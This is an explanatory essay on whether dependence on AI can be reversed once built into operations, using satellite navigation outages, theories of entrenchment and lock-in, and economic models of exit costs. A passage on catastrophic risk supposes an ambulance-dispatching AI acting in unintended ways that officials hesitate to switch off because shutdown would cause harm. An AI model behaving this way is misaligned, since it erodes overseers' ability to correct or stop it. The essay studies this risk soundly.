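# Can dependence on AI be reversed once it is built into everyday operations?

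## What would count as reversing dependence on AI?

Organisations that bring artificial intelligence into routine work tend to adapt to it, a process called absorption. They hire fewer people for the tasks the system handles, their staff practise those tasks less, managers promise faster service, and engineers connect other software to the system's output. Absorption that goes far enough produces dependence, which means that losing the AI system would stop a function or make it much worse, slower or more expensive. People disagree about whether dependence can be reversed, and much of the disagreement is about what "reversed" means.

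Satellite navigation is a convenient comparison for AI because drivers, firms and public services have reorganized around it, people have used it for decades, and economists have estimated the cost of losing it. Receivers in phones, ships and cranes use satellite signals to work out their position and the exact time. The American GPS is the best known of several such systems, called global navigation satellite systems (GNSS).

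### Use, dependence and replacement

Someone can use a tool every day and lose little when it fails. In *Habitual use of GPS negatively impacts spatial memory during self-guided navigation*, Dahmani and Bohbot (2020) measured use and dependence separately by giving drivers in Montreal two questionnaires. The first covered how often they used GPS in various situations, and the second covered how dependent on it they felt, with items about getting lost or anxious without it. But the second questionnaire still measured a feeling, and a driver who feels anxious without GPS might cope well without it.

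The money lost in an outage is a harder measure of dependence. Flytkjær and Sabri (2023), in *The economic impact on the UK of a disruption to GNSS*, estimated what satellite navigation is worth to British sectors each year and what a seven-day outage would cost them. The estimated loss for finance is zero, even though the sector uses the signals constantly to meet European rules that require high-frequency traders to stamp transactions to within 100 microseconds of universal time. Most institutions have atomic clocks that can hold the time for about a month. These clocks are a fallback, meaning a way of doing the work without the system, kept ready for use. They would not cover a three-month outage, so any statement about dependence needs to specify how long the outage lasts.

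For emergency services, by contrast, the same estimates value tracking vehicles and crews by satellite at £110.4 million a year, but put the cost of losing that ability for one week at £1,968.7 million. The weekly loss is larger because the two figures use different baselines. The yearly benefit compares Britain with a Britain that never adopted satellite navigation for this job and does it another way, while the outage figure assumes that the present system loses its signal overnight. The difference is roughly the cost of having adapted to satellite navigation. London Economics' *Economic impact to the UK of a disruption to GNSS* (2017), an earlier edition of the study, makes the general point that an unexpected loss costs far more than the technology adds over a well-functioning alternative. O'Connor, Gallaher and colleagues (2019) valued GPS for the United States in the same two ways.

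People often respond to a failing system by replacing it with another, which leaves them just as dependent. In March 2026, when military jamming during the war between the United States, Israel and Iran disrupted GPS in Dubai, the delivery driver Saeed Ahmed tried two other navigation apps and told the news site Rest of World that "it was the same". Larger remedies also swap one system for another. The National's *No direction home* (2026) reports that TrustPoint, a Californian company, plans its own constellation of satellites to withstand jamming. The UK government has proposed investigating a sovereign regional system. Both might make navigation more reliable, but drivers would still depend on satellites.

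*Computing, Complexity and Degrowth* (2025) applies the social critic Ivan Illich's term "radical monopoly" to digital technology. In a radical monopoly, a type of product dominates, whatever the brand, and people can no longer meet a need without it. A company that switches from one laboratory's AI model to another's has changed brands but still depends on AI. Reversing that dependence would mean performing the function without AI again, with acceptable quality, cost and delay.

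### How far back, how fast, and who has to act

That definition depends heavily on what counts as "acceptable", as British control rooms show. Without satellite tracking, dispatchers would return to radio calls and marks on paper maps. Flytkjær and Sabri assume this would require six extra staff around the clock at each of more than 200 centres, adding only £2.0 million in wages over the week. But they also assume that police and fire crews would arrive two minutes later and ambulances four, and they value those delays at £1,737 million. The old method is still available and would add little to the wage bill, but the service would be worse.

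The staffing figure also depends on the centres being able to recruit and train these people quickly. Any delay would add its own cost. RTI's *Analyzing the Importance of the Global Positioning System Throughout the U.S. Economy*, which discusses the American estimates, puts the loss from a complete GPS outage at $1 billion a day, possibly more during planting season, and notes that the effects would depend on how fast each industry could return to older technology.

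Who has to act also matters. For a single driver, going back is mostly a nuisance. Muhammad Asif, who has driven in Dubai for more than 20 years, told Rest of World that he ignores the map when it shows 40 minutes for a trip he is about to finish in five. Vansh Gupta, eight months into the job, struggled at first and then learned to work from the full written address. A private motorist in Dawn's *Ships on land and cars in the sea* found her way by road signs. All three had a fallback because other people had kept up the city's signs and addresses.

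Evidence on what drivers lose by relying on GPS is mixed. Among Dahmani and Bohbot's 50 drivers, those with more lifetime hours of GPS use had worse spatial memory when they had to navigate unaided. The researchers retested only 13 of them three years later, a very small sample, and in that group heavier GPS use was associated with a steeper decline. *Use of GPS might reduce environmental knowledge and sense of direction* (Hedrih, 2024) describes a later meta-analysis, which found that people who relied more on GPS knew their surroundings slightly less well but found no significant link between GPS reliance and the ability to find the way.

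Reversing dependence is harder for a delivery firm than for its drivers. Raman Pathak, who runs the logistics company Jeebly in the United Arab Emirates, told Rest of World that jamming disrupted the software that assigns orders to drivers. Operations teams at such firms then step in manually, which slows the work, and some companies abandon the automated process altogether for a while. This works only if the firm still employs people who can assign orders. If the firm has promised delivery within the hour because guided drivers can manage that, it may not be able to keep the promise without guidance, even with drivers who know every street. The firm, not its drivers, would have to decide whether to hire more people or promise less.

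Across a city, individual skill helps even less. London Economics expected congestion to slow every motorist, including commuters who know their route, because so many others would lose their way. Automatic container cranes would stop, and the later study found no alternative or mitigation for them. It put the week's loss in port operations at £1,309.2 million. Airlines, which keep several backup technologies, would lose very little. A city can therefore have some services that could do without satellites immediately and others that would first need new equipment and staff. Many of the people in charge may not know which kind they run, because the UK government describes awareness of satellite navigation as "out of step with our actual dependence upon it".

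All of these figures concern a sudden failure, not a planned withdrawal. With several years' notice, a port could buy other cranes and a control room could train dispatchers. They would still pay a one-off exit cost for retraining, rebuilding and lost output. After that, the continuing loss should be closer to the yearly benefit, which Flytkjær and Sabri put at £13.6 billion for the whole country, or about £260 million a week. They estimate that a sudden week-long outage would cost £7.6 billion, nearly thirty times as much. The comparison is rough, since the outage figure includes port operations and the benefit figure doesn't, but the gap is wide enough that the damage from an outage is only weak evidence that a prepared exit would be ruinous.

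### What people mean by "irreversible"

The word runs together three obstacles: being unable to go back, being unwilling to pay for it, and no longer wanting to.

The plainest case of irreversible dependence is inability, when the equipment has gone or nobody remains who can do the work or teach it. *The enrichment paradox* (2026) uses a mathematical model of human skill under growing delegation to AI. In the model, a civilisation that has completely handed over a capability could not recover it through policy alone if the AI then disappeared. The paper also predicts that recovery after the removal of AI would be uneven, and leaves that prediction for others to test.

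Far more often, people could go back but decide it isn't worth it. Economists and historians of technology call this lock-in, when users stay with a technology because leaving would take more money or effort than staying, even if an alternative would serve them better. Definitions differ on how hard it is to leave. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) describes lock-in as making choices difficult to reverse, through sunk costs, routines and the need to coordinate with others. *Expert Assessment* (2025), a study of AI's environmental risks, describes it as making alternatives effectively inaccessible. Only the first definition leaves room for users to change their minds when the stakes rise.

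People will tolerate more disruption when the stakes are high. Al-Monitor (2026) reports that Gulf states have jammed satellite signals over their own shores to ward off Iranian drones, accepting the disruption to their own traffic and deliveries. Israel did the same for a year in 2024. None of these governments ended its country's dependence on satellites, but each accepted a loss that an economist in peacetime would have listed among the reasons the signal was indispensable.

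The remaining obstacle is a change in what people want. *The Silent Cost of Artificial Intelligence Assistance* (2026), a theoretical paper, uses "preference inversion" for a state in which people experience their dependence as a preference and don't want to recover the ability they gave up. The idea is hard to test because, from outside, this state looks like ordinary satisfaction with a better tool. One rough check would be to ask whether people would still choose the system if they could regain the old skill without effort. If they would, their dependence probably doesn't need reversing.

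Some people who sincerely say they can't go back to working without AI may be wrong. *GPS navigation assistance is associated with driving mobility in older drivers* reports that healthy older people who used GPS more rated their sense of direction lower, but showed no impairment on objective navigation tests. The paper suggests that confidence, more than ability, may determine who uses GPS. Identifying the obstacle matters because training helps people who have lost a skill, but not a firm that has the skill and won't pay the wages.

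### Why the question belongs to the study of catastrophic risk

A common answer to fears about dangerous AI is that people can switch it off. Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, accept that this often works, but note that it assumes someone notices the danger in time, the danger sits in components people can reach, and stopping it doesn't create a greater hazard. Dependence undermines the last assumption, because shutting down an AI that everyday operations rely on could do more harm than leaving it running.

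Suppose an AI system dispatches a country's ambulances, and engineers find signs, but not proof, that it has begun to act in ways nobody intended. If switching it off would delay every ambulance by four minutes, as in the British estimate for satellite tracking, the harm from acting would be certain and immediate, while the harm from waiting would only be suspected. An official with full legal authority and a working switch might well leave the system on, and by the next warning the service may have adapted to it further. The power to switch a system off protects little if using it would do more immediate harm than anyone will accept. Sienicki and Sienicki therefore ask whether delegation "remains reversible in practice", because a nominal right to withdraw it is not enough.

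The same trouble could also develop slowly, without an emergency. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) lists enfeeblement, the erosion of human abilities through overdependence, among the risks of AI. Under the hypothesis of gradual disempowerment, people could also lose influence over the economy, culture and the state. It is still unclear how likely any of this is. Sienicki and Sienicki offer a framework for examining such pathways but decline to estimate their probability.

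### The two rival claims

The case for irreversibility begins with small procedural decisions that people hand over to AI and that nobody cares enough to defend. Staffing, deadlines, other software and what customers will tolerate then adjust, until the old way of working exists on paper but no longer fits its surroundings. In *The First Decision Humanity Cannot Undo* (2025), an essay on this process, Future Human Hypothesis writes that "absorption leaves no clean edge to pull back from". On this view, the old method can fail even if it is still allowed and remembered, because the conditions under which it gave acceptable results have disappeared. Each adjustment was reasonable, but different people made them, so no one person can reverse them all. There was also no moment when stopping was obviously right, and people can see the threshold only after they have crossed it.

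The opposing case is that people made all those adjustments and can make them again. Staffing levels, contracts and delivery promises are decisions. Changing many of them together is expensive, but societies accept the expense when they have enough reason, and they can spread it over years if they plan the exit. A deeply absorbed system can also still be separable, meaning that people can take it out without rebuilding much of what surrounds it. Finance built satellite time into every trade but kept its own clocks. As Sienicki and Sienicki argue, failure to recover by some date doesn't establish permanent loss; anyone who claims permanence has to explain why every realistic route back would stay closed.

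## Why might an absorbed system be impossible to take out?

The case for irreversibility, which Future Human Hypothesis makes without offering data, comes down to four premises and a conclusion:

1. People hand over minor decisions first.
2. The surroundings then adapt to the system that makes those decisions.
3. The old way of working survives but no longer fits.
4. No single step looks like a decision to become dependent.
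5. Therefore, by the time anyone wants to reverse the dependence, reversal is out of reach.

Sociologists, historians and critics of technology worked out most of these ideas decades earlier, while studying electricity, cars and computer networks. Their work supports the premises well but gives much less support to the conclusion, which several of them rejected.

### Why people notice late

People can stop noticing a system even as they rely on it more. Star and Ruhleder (1996) explain how in *Steps Toward an Ecology of Infrastructure*. They treat infrastructure as a relationship between a technology and the people who use it, whereas the word usually refers to objects such as pipes and power lines. A cook takes the water supply for granted while making dinner, but it is the focus of a plumber's work. Star and Ruhleder therefore ask when something is an infrastructure, and for whom.

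"Steps Toward an Ecology of Infrastructure" lists eight properties of infrastructure. It is built into other structures, reaches beyond a single event or site, and supports each task without being set up again. Newcomers learn to take it for granted as they join a group. It shapes working habits and is shaped by them. It connects to other tools through standards, and it grows on top of older systems, as when optical fibre is laid along old railway lines. People notice it when it breaks.

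Most of this would apply to AI that sorts an office's incoming cases. A clerk who joined after the software arrived has never seen an unsorted pile, so she may not think of sorting as a task. But the engineer who maintains the software sees it every day, so the premise that nobody notices an absorbed system is only partly right. Whether managers recognize the dependence may depend largely on which of the two they ask.

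A system isn't always absorbed, though, even when people like it. Star and Ruhleder developed their account while studying the Worm Community System, a failed attempt to link some 1,400 biologists working on a tiny worm. Over three years, they interviewed and observed more than 100 biologists at 25 laboratories. Most said they liked the system, but most had not signed on, and many used early internet tools instead.

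Even attentive people may notice harm late, because the evidence arrives late. In 1980 David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology policy, described what later writers call the dilemma of control. While a technology is young, people could control it but know too little about its harmful effects to justify doing so. By the time they know enough, "control has become costly and slow", as Genus and Stirling quote him in *Collingridge and the dilemma of control* (2018). *Social Control of Technological Risks*, a law review article, explains that waiting is hard to avoid because a technology's effects become evident only as people deploy it, scale it up and embed it in social and economic life. An office that tests AI with ten clerks can measure the AI's error rate, but not how well the office would cope with an outage after half the staff have left.

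Collingridge's dilemma doesn't apply equally in every case. *Collingridge's dilemma and technoscience* (2010) traces it to assumptions about timing, knowledge and who has the power to act, and questions all of them. Some consequences of adopting AI can be predicted with simple arithmetic, though others are hard to foresee.

### How the surroundings adapt

Collingridge called the later part of the problem entrenchment. As a technology spreads, other technologies and practices come to depend on it, so changing it means changing them too. He used "control cost" for the cost of applying a remedy once a decision turns out to be mistaken. His case studies included high-rise housing, nuclear power, large irrigation schemes and the American space shuttle. Long lead times, large units, heavy capital spending and reliance on specialised infrastructure made mistakes in these cases slow and expensive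 to correct.

By those indicators, office AI looks easy to abandon, at least from the user's side, because a firm can rent it by the month and risk little of its own capital. But a manager who looks only at the software contract will underestimate the control cost, much of which comes from the staff who have left and the promises the firm has made to customers.

*Networks of Power* (1983), by the historian Thomas Hughes, follows the growth of electric power systems, and *Thomas Hughes on electric power as a sociotechnical system* (2020) summarises the book's idea of "technological momentum". *Momentum*, another introduction to the idea, explains that once people have made the basic decisions about a system, it tends to continue in the same direction. Organisations whose work is tied to a large system add to its momentum. With AI, these would include suppliers, consultants and trainers who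 earn their living from it. Even without openly opposing withdrawal, they would have good reason to advise a client with a faulty system to replace it rather than remove it.

The sociologist Michel Callon came closest to defining irreversibility exactly, in a chapter of *A Sociology of Monsters*, edited by Law (1991). Callon's basic unit is the "translation", in which one participant defines the roles of others. For instance, a manager who installs case-handling software gives clerks the role of checking its output and customers the role of filling in its forms. Such an arrangement becomes more irreversible as it gets harder to return to the point where it was only one option among several, and as it does more to determine later arrangements. Irreversibility is therefore a matter of degree, and it can grow even if the original software doesn't change, because people keep building new arrangements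 on it.

Callon proposes that an arrangement becomes harder to change as its connections grow more numerous and varied. In a tightly connected network, anyone who redefines one element has to renegotiate the others. Standards strengthen the effect, because once all equipment has to fit the same plug, people stop considering equipment that doesn't. Training does too, since a skilled machinist can't work without the machine. Callon offers this as a proposition, without measurements. If it holds, the number of other systems and routines that use an AI system's output is probably a better guide to how easily it can be removed than the sophistication of the model.

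Standards can also make removal easier. Callon notes that a highly standardised network can work like a black box, with known inputs and outputs. If an AI system receives a form and returns a decision in a fixed format, a team of people large enough to keep up could do the same, and the programs around them wouldn't have to change.

### When the old way no longer fits

People can remember an old way of doing things and still be unable to use it. Illich (1973) made this central to his account of radical monopoly in *Tools for Conviviality*. People in Los Angeles still knew how to walk, but cars had shaped the city so thoroughly that walking no longer took them where they needed to go.

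Illich reports that in 1945, owners built or took full responsibility for building 32 per cent of one-family homes in Massachusetts. By 1970 the share had fallen to 11 per cent, even though industry had become better able to produce tools and materials for these owners. Illich blames unions, building codes, mortgage rules and markets, but his figures can't separate those causes from a simple preference for buying a finished house.

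Rules can make an absorbed system especially hard to remove, because they can turn a higher standard into the legal minimum. Mexico set minimum standards for new homes to protect buyers, and Illich objected that a man building his own house in his spare time couldn't meet them. Similarly, if a regulator required insurers to answer every claim within a day because AI had made that possible, an insurer that went back to manual handling might break the law.

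A hypothetical office shows how far the old way can fall short without anyone forgetting anything.

| Stage | Workers | Cases per worker per day | Cases handled per day |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Before AI | 100 | 10 | 1,000 |
| With AI | 50 | 40 | 2,000 |
| After losing AI | 50 | 10 | 500 |

The office's fifty remaining workers are as fast as before, but they could never have handled its current 2,000 cases a day by hand. Without the AI, they can handle only a quarter of that load. Santa Clara University's *How AI Threatens Human Freedom* distinguishes dependency from deskilling, in which people lose an ability. Dependency can arise even when nobody has lost an ability, as when AI takes on more work than people could have done themselves.

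The share of its load that an office can handle without AI is N × h ÷ L, where N is the number of workers, h is the number of cases each can handle by hand in a day, and L is the daily load. In the example that is 50 × 10 ÷ 2,000, or 25 per cent, because the office halved its staff from 100 and doubled its load from 1,000. If it had made only one of these changes, it could still handle half its load without AI. If it had made neither, it could switch the AI off and handle everything, but the AI would have saved no wages and served no extra customers, which were presumably the reasons for buying it. In this office, the benefit of the AI and the dependence on it come from the same two decisions.

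Returning to 1,000 cases a day would take 50 more workers. Keeping up with 2,000 would take 150 more, making the staff twice as large as it was before AI. The smaller target counts as reversal only if the old volume is still acceptable, and Collingridge's "hedging circle" suggests why it may not be. He argued that energy planners expand supply because they expect demand to grow, and consumers then adjust to the larger supply, which produces the expected growth. Similarly, because the office now answers quickly, people may start to submit cases they would once have settled themselves. Some of that demand might disappear if the service slowed down, but people who had arranged their work around quick answers would still suffer in the meantime.

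Recruitment takes time as well. Suppose the office can hire and train ten people a month, and each month has 20 working days. If the AI disappears overnight, the office needs fifteen months to grow from 50 workers to 200, and by then it has a backlog of 240,000 cases, equal to six months of incoming work. If it keeps the AI running while it recruits, it pays the same wages over those fifteen months and no backlog forms. These numbers are invented, and a real office would put urgent cases first, so it could lose less than three-quarters of the value of its work even if it handled three-quarters fewer cases. Still, as with satellite navigation, much of the damage comes from the lack of notice.

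### Does the conclusion follow?

All four premises could be true of this office and the conclusion could still be false. The premises show that the old method fails in the new surroundings, but concluding that it is out of reach also requires that nobody can change those surroundings again in time. In this example, somebody can change them by hiring people.

Most of the scholars behind the argument left room for reversal. Collingridge called late control costly and slow rather than impossible. Callon wrote that every translation, however secure it looks, is reversible in principle. Illich wrote that people generally discover a radical monopoly "only when it is too late", but in the next paragraph he said that the public could break one if it saw that ending it would cost less than maintaining it.

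Someone who believes in irreversibility can fairly reply that cost and delay matter most in practice. If rebuilding the staff takes fifteen months and the AI starts doing serious damage within one, it doesn't help that reversal is possible in principle. But this shows only that an office with no spare staff cannot reverse within a month, and the office could have kept some. The believer can add that the cost keeps rising as people build new arrangements on the old ones. It probably does for a while, through the increasing returns and exit costs that economists have studied, but nothing in the premises shows that it rises without limit.

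A more radical answer is that an absorbed system has no clear boundary along which to remove it. Future Human Hypothesis argues that the belief that people can undo whatever they build assumes a separation between system and environment, and that absorption removes this separation. Callon also denied that a technical object has a clear inside and outside, and some critics fault Collingridge for dividing technology from society too sharply. They may well be right about how technologies develop, but to reverse its dependence, the office only has to handle cases acceptably without the AI. It can do that even if traces of the AI remain in its forms, habits and customers' expectations, and even if it works very differently from before.

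### Adaptation in the other direction

If organisations can adapt to the presence of AI, they can presumably adapt to its absence. Hughes thought people had more control over technology than they supposed. The American Heritage interview with him, *We Get the Technology We Deserve*, describes how nervous small-town councils in Victorian England delayed electrification for years, and reports that such episodes convinced him technology is "quite tamable". Callon observed that tightly connected networks sometimes break down, as when markets collapse or scientific specialties split up.

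Neither example quite shows that dependence on a technology can be reversed. The councils stopped electricity before their towns depended on it, so they showed that people can refuse a technology, which is easier than removing one. And the collapse of a market may leave no working alternative.

The best reply to the optimist is that an office can absorb AI without a plan, but reversal needs someone to plan it and pay for it. Each step of adoption saved the office money, because when a worker left, the software took over the work and the wage bill fell. The early steps of reversal cost money and bring no benefit while the AI is still running, because the 51st worker has nothing to do that the software and the other 50 aren't already doing. Illich noticed a similar difficulty with traffic, where many more people opposed cars than opposed driving them.

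The most persuasive part of the case for irreversibility is that the early steps of removing a system bring losses, while the gains come later. This is a reason to expect that dependence won't fade if nobody takes charge of reversing it, even where many people regret it. A manager with authority over staffing, deadlines and software can accept the early losses for the sake of the later gains, as firms do with any long investment. Nobody has that authority across a whole economy, so the problem is much harder to overcome there.

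### A threshold that people see only afterwards

The claim of irreversibility in Future Human Hypothesis is hard to test because it depends on a hidden threshold. If an organisation manages to remove an AI system, a believer can say that the threshold hadn't yet been reached, and if it tries and fails, that the threshold had been. If it never tries, there is no evidence either way. No result would count against the claim. Callon accepted part of this difficulty, since he thought people could measure irreversibility only by testing an arrangement, and that no test was final.

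The believer's best answer is to choose measures in advance. These could include the share N × h ÷ L for staffing, the months needed to hire the missing workers, and the number of other programs that stop without the AI's output. The believer could then predict that organisations beyond certain values will fail to resume their work, and check the prediction against those that try. The essay gives no such values, but its underlying idea allows others to set them.

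However, a figure that managers can calculate in advance makes the threshold much less hidden. The office's managers could have worked out the 25 per cent figure from their own records on any day, including the day before they cut the staff. A problem shared by many organisations is harder to see, because it would not show up in any single office's records. Each office may be right that it could hire 150 people if it alone needed them. But if every office in the city loses the same AI system in the same week, they will all be trying to hire the same people.

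Managers' belief that an AI system can't be removed can also help make it true. Technology and Society's *Is the AI "Revolution" the Latest Example of Technological Change Driving History?* (2026) opens with Gabrielle Hecht and Michael Thad Allen's remark that technology may not drive history, but influential people's belief that it does "has real consequences". Managers who are sure they can never go back have little reason to keep old procedures up to date or to find out how many people they would need to work without the system, so after some years they may no longer be able to go back.

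Collingridge drew the opposite lesson from his own dilemma. He wanted people to keep several technical options open, and to prefer those with low fixed costs when they couldn't tell how expensive a mistake would be. He also wanted public scrutiny to continue after a technology was entrenched, and accepted that this would sometimes mean reversing deep commitments. Genus and Stirling find that the many writers who cite the dilemma seldom engage deeply with the rest of his work.

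## How do costs and other people's choices hold AI in place?

A firm can regret adopting AI and still be right to keep it. It can't recover the money it spent on adopting the system, and leaving would cost more, so leaving is worthwhile only if the system becomes quite bad. Other people's choices can also keep the firm from leaving, because a tool that everyone uses is often worth more to each user than a better one that nobody else has.

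### The gap between adopting and leaving

Suppose a firm knows exactly what AI is worth to it and that this will never change. Let B be the yearly benefit, meaning how much better the firm does with AI than without it, before paying for it. Running the system costs c a year, adopting it costs K once, leaving it costs X once, and i is the interest rate. The firm adopts AI if

B > c + iK

and, once it has adopted, leaves only if

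B < c − iX.

Multiplying the one-off costs by the interest rate turns them into yearly ones. Say the system costs 100 a year to run, 200 to adopt and 300 to leave, and interest is 10 per cent. The adoption cost is equivalent to 20 a year, so the firm adopts if the yearly benefit is above 120. The 300 it would spend on leaving could earn 30 a year elsewhere, so the firm tolerates a yearly loss of up to 30 and leaves only if the benefit falls below 70.

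When the benefit is between 70 and 120, whether a firm uses AI depends on its history. If AI would bring each of two firms a benefit of 90, one could sensibly use it while the other sensibly didn't. The one that uses it loses 10 a year and wouldn't adopt it if it were starting afresh. Economists call this hysteresis, an effect that outlasts its cause.

The exit threshold falls as absorption proceeds, because every dismissed worker and every connected program adds to the exit cost, X. If X grew to 1,000, the threshold would be zero, and the firm would keep paying 100 a year for a system that made it no better off than working without one. That is close to what people mean when they call dependence irreversible. But even this firm would leave if the benefit became negative, for example because the AI's errors cost the firm more than its work earned. The formula includes only damage that the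 firm itself pays for, so the firm could keep using a system that harms the public long after society would want it gone.

### Why uncertainty makes firms wait

Uncertainty about AI's future value widens the gap. In *Entry and Exit Decisions under Uncertainty*, Dixit (1989) analysed a firm whose output price follows a random walk, so past movements don't help predict the next one. The firm waits until its revenue exceeds c + iK before it enters a business, and stays in even when revenue falls below c − iX. Dixit compares both positions to call options, which give their holder the right, but not the duty, to buy something, because an idle firm can pay to enter and an active one can pay to leave. Either can also wait, which is valuable when a mistake is expensive to undo.

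The firm in the example can gain by waiting before it decides whether to drop the AI. If its benefit had fallen to 60 and was certain to stay there, keeping the AI would lose 40 a year, equivalent to 400 today, and the firm would do better to leave for 300. Now imagine that the benefit will either rise or fall by 50 next year, with equal chances, and then stay where it is. The average is still 60, but the firm can wait a year, at a loss of 40, and then decide. If the benefit rises to 110, the firm keeps the AI and earns 10 a year, worth 100 in total. If it falls to 10, the firm leaves and pays the 300 then. The two outcomes average a loss of 100. Adding the 40 lost while waiting gives 140, or about 127 in today's money, compared with 300 for leaving now.

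Waiting therefore costs less than half as much as leaving at once, even though the benefit is already below the old exit threshold of 70. With this much uncertainty, the exit threshold drops to about 28. The adoption threshold rises from 120 to about 162, because a firm that hasn't yet adopted also gains from waiting.

Dixit's numerical solutions showed significant hysteresis even when sunk costs, which a firm can't recover, were small. *Investment and Hysteresis* (Dixit, 1992) uses the same reasoning to explain why firms stay in business for long periods despite operating losses. A manager disappointed by an AI system has an extra reason to wait if a better or cheaper version may arrive within the year.

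More uncertainty doesn't always have this effect, though. *Sunk-Cost Hysteresis* finds that larger sunk costs tend to widen the gap, but the effect of greater volatility depends on where the uncertainty comes from. It also finds that well-entrenched firms are more likely to leave when shocks last longer. That makes sense, because a firm has less to gain by waiting out a bad period it doesn't expect to end. A few weeks of poor output probably wouldn't persuade a firm to remove its AI, but a permanent change in the law might.

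### How popularity can lock in a technology

Sunk costs alone shouldn't hold a technology in place for ever, because equipment wears out and its owner then has to choose again. Railways show why the old choice can survive anyway. More than half of the world's routes use a track width of 4 feet 8½ inches, which the engineer George Stephenson carried over from horse-drawn coal trams. Puffert points out in *Path Dependence*, an overview of how past choices constrain later ones, that none of the original equipment is still in use. But railway operators almost never replace all their track and rolling stock at once, so new wheels have to fit old rails. They also want their trains to run on their neighbours' track.

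The economist W. Brian Arthur (1983) modeled this process in *On Competing Technologies and Historical Small Events*. In his model, each adoption of a technology makes it more valuable to the next adopter, which economists call increasing returns. Two new technologies, A and B, compete to replace an old one. Each buyer chooses when their old machine wears out and then keeps that choice. Half the buyers naturally prefer A and half prefer B, and they arrive in random order.

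Puffert gives an example, with figures adapted from Arthur's later work, in which buyers choose between technologies A and B. At first, buyers get a benefit of 10 from the technology they prefer and 8 from the other, and every ten adoptions of a technology raise its benefit to the next buyer by 1. Early buyers choose the one they prefer. But once A is more than 20 adoptions ahead, even people who would have preferred B benefit more from A, so B attracts no more buyers. Which technology wins depends on who happened to buy early.

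The worse technology can also win. In another of Arthur's examples, technology A is worth 10 to its first buyer and gains 1 with every ten adoptions, while B starts at only 4 but gains 3. After 90 adoptions each, B would be worth 31 and A only 19. But every buyer compares what the technologies are worth at that moment, so everyone chooses A, and nobody adopts B.

Small incentives do little to undo lock-in. Arthur imagines an island where all drivers have settled on one side of the road, and notes that offering individual drivers modest incentives to switch sides would probably fail. The published version, *Competing Technologies, Increasing Returns, and Lock-In by Historical Events* (Arthur, 1989), makes the same point about standard taxes and subsidies, and adds that people's expectations about what others will choose can make lock-in worse.

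### When each is stuck but all could leave

Hila (2026), in *The Human-AI Delegation-Verification Dilemma*, adapts Arthur's model to people who delegate work to AI. Leaving out the subscripts, the formula is

U(n) = P(n)/C + rn.

U is what a user gains from delegating, and n is the number of people who delegate. P(n) is the quality of the results and C is the cost of getting them, including effort, so P(n)/C is quality per unit of cost. In the last term, which comes from Arthur, each user adds r to everyone's gain, perhaps because colleagues share formats and can work at the same pace.

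Arthur's version treats the first term, quality, as fixed. Hila lets it change with adoption and argues that it falls beyond some threshold, because errors spread unnoticed and people become less able to judge the results. The benefit from other people's adoption, rn, keeps growing, so users can go on delegating while the work gets worse. Hila calls one result "delegation lock-in", in which people who would rather check AI output carefully stop because checking slows them down and most others have given it up.

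Hila compares careful with careless use of AI, and Arthur's buyers never leave the technology they chose, but their reasoning can be extended to giving up AI altogether. Suppose 100 people all use AI, and quality has fallen until P(n)/C is only 4. The old way of working would give 6, and either method gains 0.05 for each other person using it. Everyone now gets 4 + 0.05 × 99, or about 9. Anyone who left alone would get only 6, because nobody else would be using the old method. If they all left together, each would get 6 + 0.05 × 99, or about 11.

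| Others who have left | Gain from staying with AI | Gain from leaving |
|---:|---:|---:|
| 0 | 8.95 | 6.00 |
| 15 | 8.20 | 6.75 |
| 30 | 7.45 | 7.50 |
| 60 | 5.95 | 9.00 |
| 99 | 4.00 | 10.95 |

In this example, no one can reverse the dependence alone, but the group could if everyone stopped using AI at about the same time. Nobody has lost a skill and there is no exit cost, so the only obstacle is coordinating the withdrawal.

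Once 30 of the 100 people have stopped using AI, each of the other 70 does slightly better by stopping too, so they wouldn't all have to agree in advance. But until others joined them, the first 30 would have their gain drop from about 9 to about 7.5, and the people still using AI would lose about as much. Halfway through, the withdrawal would look like a mistake to nearly everyone. A large enough subsidy could get it started. If people decide one by one, paying each person who stops 3 a year would persuade everyone to stop, but paying 2 would persuade nobody. The payments could end once everyone had stopped.

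The example depends heavily on r. If each fellow user added less than about 0.02, people would gain by leaving on their own, without coordinating. The old way would once have had the same advantage of numbers, so the first person to adopt AI would have needed it to be worth about 11 without any fellow users. For these 100 people to have escaped that earlier lock-in, AI must once have been much better than it is now, as Hila's falling quality would allow, or many of them must have adopted it together.

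It is harder to say whether a joint exit would last. In the example, nobody would want to return to AI alone, because they would get 4 while everyone else got 11. But if a lone AI user could earn 13 by working faster and taking customers from the others, each person would be tempted to return. If they all did, they would be back at 9.

This is a prisoner's dilemma, in which each person does best by acting selfishly whatever the others do, although all would be better off if nobody did. Hila uses it to model the choice between careful and careless delegation. Colleagues who mainly need to work in the same way probably resemble the first case. Competing firms and rival states are closer to the dilemma, so an agreement between them to stop depending on AI would need enforcement. Hila suggests that disclosure rules, audits and penalties could change what people gain from delegating. Hila also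 thinks that a minority of users could remain careful, and that lock-in might break down by itself as undetected errors build up.

### The argument about the typewriter keyboard

Economists have long disagreed about how often lock-in does serious harm, and their best-known case is the QWERTY keyboard. *Clio and the Economics of QWERTY* (David, 1985) traces it to Christopher Sholes, a Milwaukee printer who rearranged the keys of his early typewriter so that its metal typebars would jam less often. The arms maker Remington took over production in 1873. At the start of the 1880s, America probably had little more than 5,000 QWERTY machines, and rivals were finding ways to avoid the jams. Some offered a more sensible "Ideal" keyboard, whose main row held ten letters that can spell over 70 per cent of English words.

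In David's account, QWERTY became the standard because of touch typing, which arrived in the late 1880s and was taught on QWERTY from the start. Offices bought the machines that typists already knew, which led more typists to learn the layout that most offices had. By then, changing a keyboard was cheaper than retraining a typist, so the makers of rival machines began to offer QWERTY. David attributes the lock-in to parts that had to fit each other, costs that fell as more people used one system, and investments in skill that were hard to undo.

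The harm depends on whether a better keyboard was available. David cites US Navy experiments from the 1940s, which suggested that retraining typists on the layout August Dvorak and W. L. Dealey patented in 1932 would pay for itself within ten days. If so, employers passed up an easy gain for decades.

*The Fable of the Keys* (Liebowitz and Margolis, 1990) found virtually no evidence that QWERTY is inferior to Dvorak's layout. According to Puffert, Liebowitz and Margolis showed that David had relied on dubious experiments, and they cited ergonomic studies that put Dvorak's advantage at two to six per cent at most. The experiments they trusted suggested that the cost of retraining would never be recovered. Even *The Dvorak Keyboard*, a guide to the layout, accepts that the Navy experiments were biased at best. *Lock-in, path dependence, and the internationalization of QWERTY* (Kay, 2013) goes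 further and argues that QWERTY and its foreign versions, such as AZERTY, solved their users' problems at the time very efficiently.

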